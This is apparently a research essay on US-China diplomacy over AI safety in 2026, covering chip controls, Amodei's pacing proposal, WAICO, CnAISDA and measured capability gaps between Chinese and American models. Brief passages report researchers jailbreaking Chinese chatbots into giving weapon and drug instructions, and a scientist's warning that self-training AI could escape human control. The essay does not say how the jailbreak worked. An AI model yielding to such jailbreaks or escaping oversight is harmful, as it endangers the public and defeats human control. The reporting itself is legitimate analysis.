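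In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer of Carnegie (2026) proposes that the two governments start with a more technical subject, how to test models for extreme risks. This would include how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave before the public can use it. He would forbid the governments to share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wants American officials to consult AI companies beforehand so that they don't accidentally give away secrets.

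This goes further than RAND, which counts evaluations among the technologies that can leak. Sheehan admitted on ChinaTalk that learning to test for an ability may help someone build it, but he thought officials could still share fairly general information. His reason for trying was that Chinese laboratories test for extreme risks much less than American ones do, and their models can hurt Americans whether or not Washington helped to test them. Officials could probably explain which dangers a laboratory tests for and what it does after a bad result without sharing the test questions.

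### Chips for safety

Under a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese promises of stronger safety measures. This would link the two subjects that McGuire wants to separate. Singer says Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke likewise argued against trading concessions on chips or tariffs for promises about cross-border dangers.

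The main problem with the bargain is that Washington cannot take back a chip it has let a company sell, and the chip will train models for years, while the safety measure China offers in return can lapse the following month without any foreigner noticing. The bargain would also reward Beijing for precautions that protect Chinese people, which might encourage it to hold back on other precautions until Washington offered something for those too.

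One argument for offering China chips is that its delegation asked for them in 2024, and Washington probably has nothing else to offer that Beijing wants as much. Delivering the chips in stages would reduce the danger of China breaking its promise, but only if someone could detect the violation.

However, Beijing may want foreign chips less than its complaints suggest. Trump has been willing to sell China the H200, an advanced chip made by the American company Nvidia, but NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that Beijing had avoided it to develop its own industry. Gewirtz described Chinese regulators who would not let laboratories buy the Nvidia chips they wanted. If Beijing turns away chips it can already buy, it might not concede much to get better ones. Trump has treated chips as a commercial matter. In an interview reported in CNA's *Warm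 embrace, fragile truce*, he suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

### Amodei's combination of a lead with cooperation

Dario Amodei has argued for years that one can worry about an AI race and still want to keep China behind. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the two concerns "aren't really opposed". Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In June he still presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies protected by export controls, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

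In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposes three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

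In the same essay, Amodei calls for keeping China behind in AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". NDTV reported that he wanted democracies to have a lead "as large as possible". To preserve that lead, he would deny China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling, and stop companies in authoritarian countries from training their models on the outputs of American models without permission (distillation).

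Both men want a larger lead, but McGuire would use it to frighten Beijing into an agreement, while Amodei would use part of it for safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If Chinese developers do not slow down too, each month of delay in America shortens the lead by a month. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous. McGuire's eight months would not cover that, and even 24 months would barely be enough. The lead might shrink more slowly than this, because a slowdown in America would also slow Chinese companies that copy American models. Even so, Amodei would need either chip controls or Chinese cooperation to get the time he asks for, which explains why he wants both.

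His expectations of Beijing are modest. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes him as hoping that Trump and Xi might agree to ban using AI to develop biological weapons. He thought a shared speed limit on AI would be "very difficult" because AI has military value.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation. That charge only partly fits Amodei, because he is asking for more regulation. McGuire, who doesn't sell AI models, reaches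 the same conclusion about chips.

### Would a China far behind bargain or race harder?

Nuclear history gives McGuire's prediction less support than he suggests. In 1962 the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but by his own account this lead produced no agreement until the Cuban missile crisis. They first limited their long-range missiles by treaty in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. McGuire also cites China's long refusal to accept serious nuclear arms control with the United States, but China's arsenal has been far smaller than America's throughout that time. Being behind did not make Beijing want limits, and he gives no strong reason why AI should be different.

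Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to pace AI that keeps it permanently in second place. They too favour pressure, but as a threat to throttle trade unless China agrees to a mutual deal. That gives Beijing a reason to agree, because agreement averts the punishment. McGuire's pressure would start at once, and Beijing could not negotiate its way out of it because export controls would be off the agenda. His plan would work better if American officials told Beijing what they would do in return for a deal.

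The reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that at least some Chinese people would rather race. China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", and KPBS reported that a Global Times editorial dismissed the essay as a veiled call to contain China. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who dreaded what AI would do to his own career but said he had no choice but to join the arms race. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu does not speak for the government, and the rivalry he described was between companies as much as countries. But if many engineers like him see American safety proposals as cover for American dominance, Chinese leaders who want to slow down will face more resistance at home.

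Chip controls have already made Beijing less willing to talk, at least for a while. Gewirtz said on ChinaTalk that when the Biden administration first proposed discussing AI safety, Beijing gave it "the cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about export controls. Beijing later agreed, without Washington accepting a chips-for-safety deal, because it decided that talking had little downside and that other countries expected the two powers to lead. The episode shows that Beijing will talk while controls remain in place, which is part of what McGuire proposes. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its models under far heavier pressure.

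In November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American chips. It requires licences for shipping such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies based in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump at the airport, and China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of their meeting. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero explained the warmth as an effort to stop further export controls. If she is right, the pressure made Beijing friendlier but no more willing to limit its AI.

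The summit may also have weakened the pressure. HeadTopics cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and quotes him saying that nobody would want to "insult China" just before a visit. In this way, meeting Chinese leaders could speed up Chinese AI slightly, even if nobody reveals anything useful. The Shenzhen summit covered trade and much else, so a separate meeting of AI experts would probably have a smaller effect. But McGuire's plan depends on an administration that can talk to Beijing and tighten controls at the same time, and Trump's has sometimes treated these as alternatives.

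Beijing can apply pressure as well. It controls much of the supply of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and the American AI boom relies on Chinese parts for data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" for this reason. In his article, McGuire does not consider how China might retaliate. If retaliation made Washington back down, the lead would stop growing before it reached the size he thinks necessary.

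### Would Washington still want an agreement?

McGuire's deal also requires the United States to limit its own models, and the country gives up more by doing so when its lead is larger. Trump has already drawn this conclusion. CBS News reported that after the September summit he told reporters the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He said he would not be "putting on brakes" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The lead he described is close to the one McGuire wants to create, but it made him less willing to share and no more willing to slow down.

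So there may be no size of American lead at which both governments would sign an agreement. While the gap is small, Beijing expects to catch up, and once it is large, Washington has less reason to hold back. Trump agreed in September to a channel for AI incidents, which suggests that a confident leader will still accept contact when it requires few concessions. Another president might value an agreement more than Trump does.

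Compliance would still be hard to check. McGuire says that nobody could verify an agreement today, but he expects Beijing to fear detection once American AI is far enough ahead. He does not explain how a better model would find a secret training project. A Plebe's Site rightly points out that outsiders could detect nuclear tests even with 1950s technology, whereas developers can train and test AI on computers cut off from any network.

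The biggest change of attitude in 2026 happened in Washington and was not caused by Chinese pressure. Gewirtz recalled that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials had openly mocked AI safety. They began to take it more seriously after Anthropic briefed them on Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Anton Leicht and Singer (2026) think something similar could happen in Beijing. They interpret China's rejection of a slowdown as a reaction to its rivalry with the United States, and Singer thinks this position may well change as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

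This possibility is missing from McGuire's three options. It resembles waiting for a Cuban Missile Crisis, except that an alarming test result might have the same effect as a disaster. It also complicates the case for maximum pressure, because chip controls that hold Chinese laboratories back would delay alarming results from their own models. Until those results came, American evidence would have to persuade Beijing, which has reason to distrust it.

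## What Beijing says it wants from AI talks

Chinese officials treat AI safety as part of a wider dispute about who may develop AI and who writes the rules for it. Since 2023 they have asked for much the same things: equal standing for every country, a central role for the United Nations, development alongside safety, access to AI for poorer countries, and an end to technology blockades. Western officials who want to discuss only terrorist use of AI and loss of control over models will find that their Chinese counterparts want to discuss these issues too.

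### The case in Beijing's terms

In June 2026, People's Daily Online (2026), the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, argued that every country needs a say in how to govern AI because it is too useful for a few rich countries to keep to themselves and its dangers cross borders. It said the United States instead stretches the idea of national security to justify barriers that slow the spread of knowledge and hold back developing countries. It also said that Europe regulates strictly, America leaves much to its companies, and poorer countries have little influence over either. It presented China as a third option for these countries.

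Zhang Linghan, a law professor interviewed for that article, said that abuse of the concept of security had badly damaged trust, and that confrontation in cyberspace made it harder for countries to cooperate on security standards and risk assessment. McGuire expects chip controls to push Beijing towards an agreement, but in Zhang's view such policies make one harder to reach. Some Americans share the worry. Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, as objecting that Anthropic had not explained how closer safety talks would survive the diplomatic effects of tighter controls.

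However, Beijing does not always follow its own principle. By late October 2026, China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI was explaining to its readers.

Beijing's preference for the UN makes sense because China has a permanent seat on the Security Council and developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly. In 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI abilities.

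But Beijing will also talk outside the UN. In September 2026, after Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an AI dialogue, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that he also asked for a central UN role and said the dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity. These positions are slightly at odds. That May, Concordia AI summarised the views of a Chinese scholar who warned that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, yet the dialogue includes only Washington and Beijing. Beijing can answer that the dialogue only supplements wider talks, but Britain could have defended the testing agreement it reached without China in the same way.

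### From the 2023 initiative to a new organisation

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a gathering for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's global programme of investment and infrastructure. In July 2025 the World AI Conference, held each year in Shanghai, followed it with an action plan of 13 proposals. The plan's safety provisions, listed in Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, go further than the promise at Bletchley to study the risks together. Countries would recognise one another's safety tests, share information about threats, trace misuse and write safety guidelines for open-source developers. However, the plan came from the conference, not directly from the central government, and nobody publicly named a ministry to carry it out.

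At the same conference Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). No G7 or EU country was among the 29, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* pointed out.

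WAICO had grown by November 2026, but its founders were still setting it up. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported on 9 November that 38 countries were founding members and that China had been the first to ratify the agreement. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it, so it is unclear whether the treaty itself is in force. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing, where an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power.

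Little of the work that officials describe concerns dangerous models. The founding agreement lists keeping AI safe among its aims, but Guo told reporters that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building up the abilities of developing countries. Klerk.ru mentions joint research, coordination of national strategies, and AI for industry and medicine. It is not clear that an organisation designed for this work would be suited to checking whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

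Xi opened the 2026 conference the day after the signing, his first appearance there in person. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He objected to stretching the concept of national security and said that AI must stay under human control.

In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Xi had spoken of "loss of control", his first known reference to that danger in AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, observed that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, whereas Xi discussed it prominently and spoke of the need for an early warning system. Arcesati cautioned that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer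 to political control or to a preference for domestic technology, and she thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about the same failures as foreign safety researchers.

### Shared terms for risks, but no slowdown

Beijing is interested in control but is still unwilling to slow down, as the foreign ministry showed when it dismissed Amodei's essay in September 2026. This refusal is consistent with Beijing's demand for development alongside safety.

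Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has proposed a way to discuss AI's dangers without limiting the pace of development. CICIR is a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Liu suggests that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks without sharing technology or revealing how their models work. They might, for example, define loss of control, or decide how serious an accident must be before one government warns the other.

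Other Chinese experts have suggested what such talks might cover. A commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, recommends three categories: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. These come from the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley. The scholar whom Concordia AI summarised wanted to limit the talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. She also warned against using security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

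Much of this matches what Washington says it wants to discuss. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible subjects.

Liu's proposal is some evidence against McGuire's suspicion that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology, since it leaves technology out. It is also close to the subjects RAND considered least likely to give away anything useful if discussed. But agreeing on definitions is easy, and a shared definition of a serious accident does not oblige anyone to report one. There is distrust at Liu's own institute too. Li Yan, who directs its work on technology and cyber security, told People's Daily Online that the misuse of large models was a challenge for all countries, but also that some Americans were playing up a Chinese threat to justify containment.

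### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

China has also created a body to deal with the foreign institutes that evaluate AI models. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first appeared publicly in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents.

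One account traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their own AI safety institutes and some of China's leading AI experts began to want an equivalent. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a conference in Beijing publicly welcomed the idea. The next month, the Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. CnAISDA became a coalition, so the government did not have to choose between the groups.

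Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. The people who helped to build it were already prominent:

- Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing;
- Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet;
- Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
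- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, who presented the association in Paris.

CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad, and it also advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models itself, although several of its members do. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain had set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

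CnAISDA's relationship with the government was unclear at first. In July 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, confirmed that its founders had the government's support. Concordia AI reported that CnAISDA organised the first main session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference that month. Chinese companies used the occasion to update their voluntary safety commitments, which now include taking part in international dialogues.

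The British and American institutes that inspired these experts predate the international network of institutes, so China's absence from the network cannot have given them the idea. Canada and France belong to the network and also divided the work among existing organisations, so China's absence does not explain why CnAISDA is a coalition either. It may help to explain why CnAISDA focuses on international engagement, since a country outside the network has more need of a body that can get it into international discussions. But Singer and colleagues also point to a domestic reason for this design, which is that it let Beijing take part in those discussions without imposing binding safety requirements on its own companies.

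The association appears more interested in joining the foreign institutes than in competing with them. In its launch document, it asked for the UN to be the central platform for AI governance and for safety institutes around the world to share their best practices. It also called for cooperation against terrorists' use of AI.

### Whether exclusion produces rival institutions

WAICO is a better example of a rival. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI.

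China's AI initiatives do not line up well with the periods when others shut it out, as they should if exclusion were the main cause. Xi launched his initiative a month after Britain confirmed China's invitation to Bletchley. Li proposed the new organisation in July 2025, after three international AI summits that had included China. China was still outside the G7, the OECD and the institutes' network, so its leaders may have felt excluded from the forums that mattered most to them. But Beijing has also been active in bodies that had not excluded it. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, notes that Beijing has set up AI cooperation frameworks for the UN, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

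Beijing would have reasons to want its own organisation even if it were invited to other countries' talks. As host, it can influence the priorities, introduce members to Chinese technology and invite others to join. In November 2026 Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said that China would welcome the United States as a member, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Washington was unlikely to accept, but the offer allows Beijing to say that the Americans are choosing to stay away.

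WAICO probably gains more appeal from the exclusion of poorer countries than from the exclusion of China. Most countries have no frontier developer and no seat in the smaller forums where rich countries discuss AI. According to Schaefer, Xi is betting that countries that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules made elsewhere will be drawn to a Shanghai alternative. Admitting China to the network of safety institutes would do nothing for Laos or Togo, so Western governments that want to weaken WAICO's appeal would have to offer something to those countries directly.

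Schaefer also sees WAICO as a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese AI products, although she wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that it is working. If she is right about its purpose, and if excluding China from talks drives countries towards WAICO, exclusion could bring Chinese developers more customers. That would help them, if only slightly, rather than restrain them.

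### Status, chips and real concern

Sceptics suspect that Beijing wants talks for prestige and relief from chip controls, and uses the language of safety to get them. The China Media Project makes the case about prestige, noting that China's 2017 national AI plan listed a stronger international position first among the benefits of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. A later safety framework used phrases familiar to foreign safety researchers, and an official commentary said it would win international trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad. Meanwhile, in late 2025, the project's researchers used an old, simple trick to get instructions for making weapons and drugs from DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots.

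Even Singer and colleagues, who are more hopeful, think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the earlier official AI talks partly as a way to steady its relations with Washington, as it had treated climate talks.

The evidence that Beijing wants talks in order to get chips is weaker. Chinese officials often complain about technology barriers, but Liu's proposal does not depend on removing them, and Beijing has kept its own companies from buying some of the chips that Washington would let them buy.

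But some Chinese experts are almost certainly worried. In 2024 Yao told an audience in Shanghai that humans would "be eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Zeng warned the UN Security Council of human extinction, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) recounts. If they had only wanted foreign approval, a general remark about responsible AI would have been enough.

It is harder to know what China's leaders think. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed them, said publicly three months later that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. Outsiders don't know whether he told the Politburo the same thing. In September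 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. Concordia AI takes part in many of the events it writes about, and the China Media Project accuses it of amplifying Beijing's promises, but the Politburo's warning appears in an official document.

Lu plausibly argues that the change came about because Chinese companies are approaching the frontier. Decision makers saw the dangers of the most advanced models as distant while Chinese models lagged, she says, and now take them more seriously. Singer and colleagues add that an accident in a Chinese laboratory would cause the leadership more trouble than one involving foreign products that most Chinese people cannot use. On both accounts, Beijing has a selfish reason to care about safety, which is more reliable than a wish to please foreigners. Lu also thinks that safety talk helps China win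 over foreign audiences, and she leaves open whether action will follow.

Open-weight models are a useful test because Beijing would have to give something up to restrict them. CnAISDA's launch document said that the world should be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. But Fu, introducing the association to foreign readers, defended open models by arguing that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Xi reaffirmed his support for open source in July 2026, although Schaefer expects stricter testing before release and tighter rules on what companies may publish. Beijing evidently wants models to be safer and also wants the rest of the world to use them.

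At CnAISDA, Beijing's desire for status and the fear of AI among some of the experts it sends abroad seem to have reinforced each other. Experts who feared a catastrophe needed official support, and Beijing's wish for a place in international discussions helped them get it. Singer and colleagues believe that including Chinese experts in meetings such as Bletchley made safety a more legitimate subject in Chinese policy. They cannot show what would have happened without those invitations, and Chinese research on the subject was already growing. But if they are right, a Western government that excludes China because Beijing mainly wants status would also make it harder for Chinese safety experts to win support at home.

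## What drives Chinese AI development and what slows it

There is little sign that leaving China out of safety talks would slow its AI development, either by denying developers something they need or by weakening the government's and companies' reasons for building AI.

Chinese companies' requests to Washington suggest that their main concerns are hardware and market access. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) ranked the requests they heard at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The most common was to remove companies from American sanctions and export-control lists. Others were for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A seat at safety talks was not on the list, though several people liked the idea of an international standard for testing the safety of models. The companies may have taken talks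 for granted, since Trump and Xi were expected to meet in September.

### Why China builds AI

China's government wanted to lead in AI well before the first safety summit. Its 2017 plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its 2025 "AI Plus" policy set targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. Local officials have their own reasons to help AI companies. According to Graylin and colleagues, these officials are assessed by their superiors on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, so they offer the companies office space, some computing power and introductions to city leaders.

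Chinese AI companies also compete with one another. The Shanghai conference featured more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later. Chinese customers pay for AI-generated video but very little for text assistants, so a growing share of the companies' revenue comes from abroad, where they compete directly with American developers. They therefore need to avoid falling far behind, whatever happens in diplomacy.

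China's armed forces also want AI. In a 2019 white paper, China's government described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that American officials and lawmakers fear China will use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. Chinese generals who expect to face American AI have the same reason to want Chinese AI whether or not China is included in safety talks.

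China wanted to be self-sufficient in chips before the American export controls, but the controls have strengthened that wish. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, no longer expects Washington to take it off the blacklist, and Beijing has steered companies away from some Nvidia chips.

Some observers think Beijing cares more about using AI across the economy over many years than about reaching the frontier first. AI Plus fits this view because its targets concern use. The way Chinese laboratories talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) fits it too. Graylin and colleagues found that these laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

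Chinese companies train models in other countries on the best foreign chips, which they would be unlikely to do if they did not care about the frontier. DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, is adding abilities such as image understanding because it considers them necessary for AGI. The Chinese government's patience may be partly forced, since it cannot get enough chips for a sprint and so has good reason to say that it never wanted one.

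If Beijing prefers slow deployment, exclusion from talks about frontier models matters even less to it. Chip controls would still hurt, because running AI for hundreds of millions of people also takes many chips.

### Which inputs talks could change

A developer needs chips, electricity, researchers, data, algorithms and money to build a frontier model, and in China it also needs the government's approval or at least its tolerance.

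Chips are the scarcest input to AI development in China, and China does not get them through safety talks. Electricity is plentiful, as China generates more than twice as much as the United States. Chip controls indirectly increase the electricity developers need, because they must use more of the weaker chips to do the same work, but cheap power makes this easier to afford.

Chinese researchers already collaborate closely with American ones. They learn from published papers, conferences and former colleagues, and would learn little more from a meeting of ministers. Chip controls do slow them down, because engineers have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips instead of improving them.

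People disagree about whether China is ahead or behind on data. Pukar Hamal, who runs the American company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model. Graylin and colleagues describe a Chinese company with free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year, and think China's advantage in health data is growing. Both could be right, because hospital records help with medical products but do little to teach a general-purpose model to write software. Summits and chip rules don't change who holds the data.

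Talks could transfer some knowledge of algorithms to China. RAND's warning about methods that improve both safety and capability is the best argument that including China might speed up its AI development. But the effect depends on what officials discuss, and they can leave such methods out.

Funding is a weakness for Chinese AI companies, though the state partly makes up for it. DeepSeek has no conventional business model, and investors expect the government to support it. Central and local governments also want shares in start-ups, which some founders resist because state ownership puts off foreign customers. These funding conditions do not depend on whether China attends a summit.

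Government priorities are the only input to Chinese AI development that talks might noticeably change, and through them China's attendance is more likely to slow development than to speed it up. If Singer and colleagues are right that international meetings helped Chinese safety experts win support at home, attending makes stricter testing rules in China slightly more likely, and excluding China would remove that small restraint.

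The table lists the likely effect of each policy. Nobody has measured most of these effects, so the entries are judgements about how each policy works.

| Input | A seat at safety talks | A chip control | A ban on access to American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No effect | Large: fewer and weaker chips, at a higher cost | No effect |
| Electricity | No effect | Small: weaker chips need more power for the same work | No effect |
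| Researchers | Very small: a few more contacts | Moderate: engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese chips | Small: researchers lose some of the best coding tools |
| Data | No effect | No direct effect | Moderate: fewer answers from stronger models to train on |
| Algorithms | Small: some safety methods also improve capability | Mixed: fewer experiments, but more effort on efficiency | Moderate: copying becomes harder |
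| Money | No direct effect | Moderate: higher costs, though the state may pay more | Mixed: higher costs, but less American competition in China |
| State direction | Small: may strengthen officials who want more testing | Moderate: strengthens the drive for self-sufficiency | Small: strengthens the same drive |

### How far Chinese models are behind

Most recent measurements put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The figures come mainly from the research group Epoch AI, the British government institute UK AISI, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI keeps a running list of its findings in *Open-weight models*, and UK AISI published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

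Several of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, without sorting them by country. Their findings are still quite informative about China, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
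| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, several subjects | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| McGuire, an advocate of tighter controls | Spring 2026 | China and the United States, no method given | 8 months |

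Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index. For each day, it measures how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American.

A lag measured this way is the time since an American model reached China's current level, so it does not predict how long China will need to reach today's American level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched an American model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

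Public tests can mislead because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Applying that correction to Epoch's estimate of four months gives nearly the eight months that CAISI found, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

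UK AISI tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. It also ran simulated attacks on computer networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months the institute measured for most of 2025. However, the institute warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

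They had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed significantly below the newest American models. One test used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser to measure how far a model could get towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and Kimi K3 was a long way behind them, though ahead of GLM-5.2. The number of months a model is behind can therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous the remaining difference is.

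All these tests cover public models, but developers in both countries may have better ones they haven't released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume China had none. The same report cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have almost caught up, while David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months.

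McGuire's figure of eight months matches CAISI's. He also estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms have. That estimate is a good measure of how much Chinese companies depend on foreign chips, but it understates how much computing they do because it leaves out the foreign chips they buy, rent or smuggle.

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, took about one-sixteenth of the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier. It scored five points lower than GPT-5 on an index where GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. The GPT-5 computing estimate is speculative, and the comparison leaves out failed experiments and whatever Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models. Even so, a developer with far fewer chips evidently does not fall behind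 in proportion.

### What chip controls have done

The first broad American controls on advanced AI chips date from 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, has mostly tightened them since. But in January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for certain chips. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences to sell these chips to China, but would now decide case by case.

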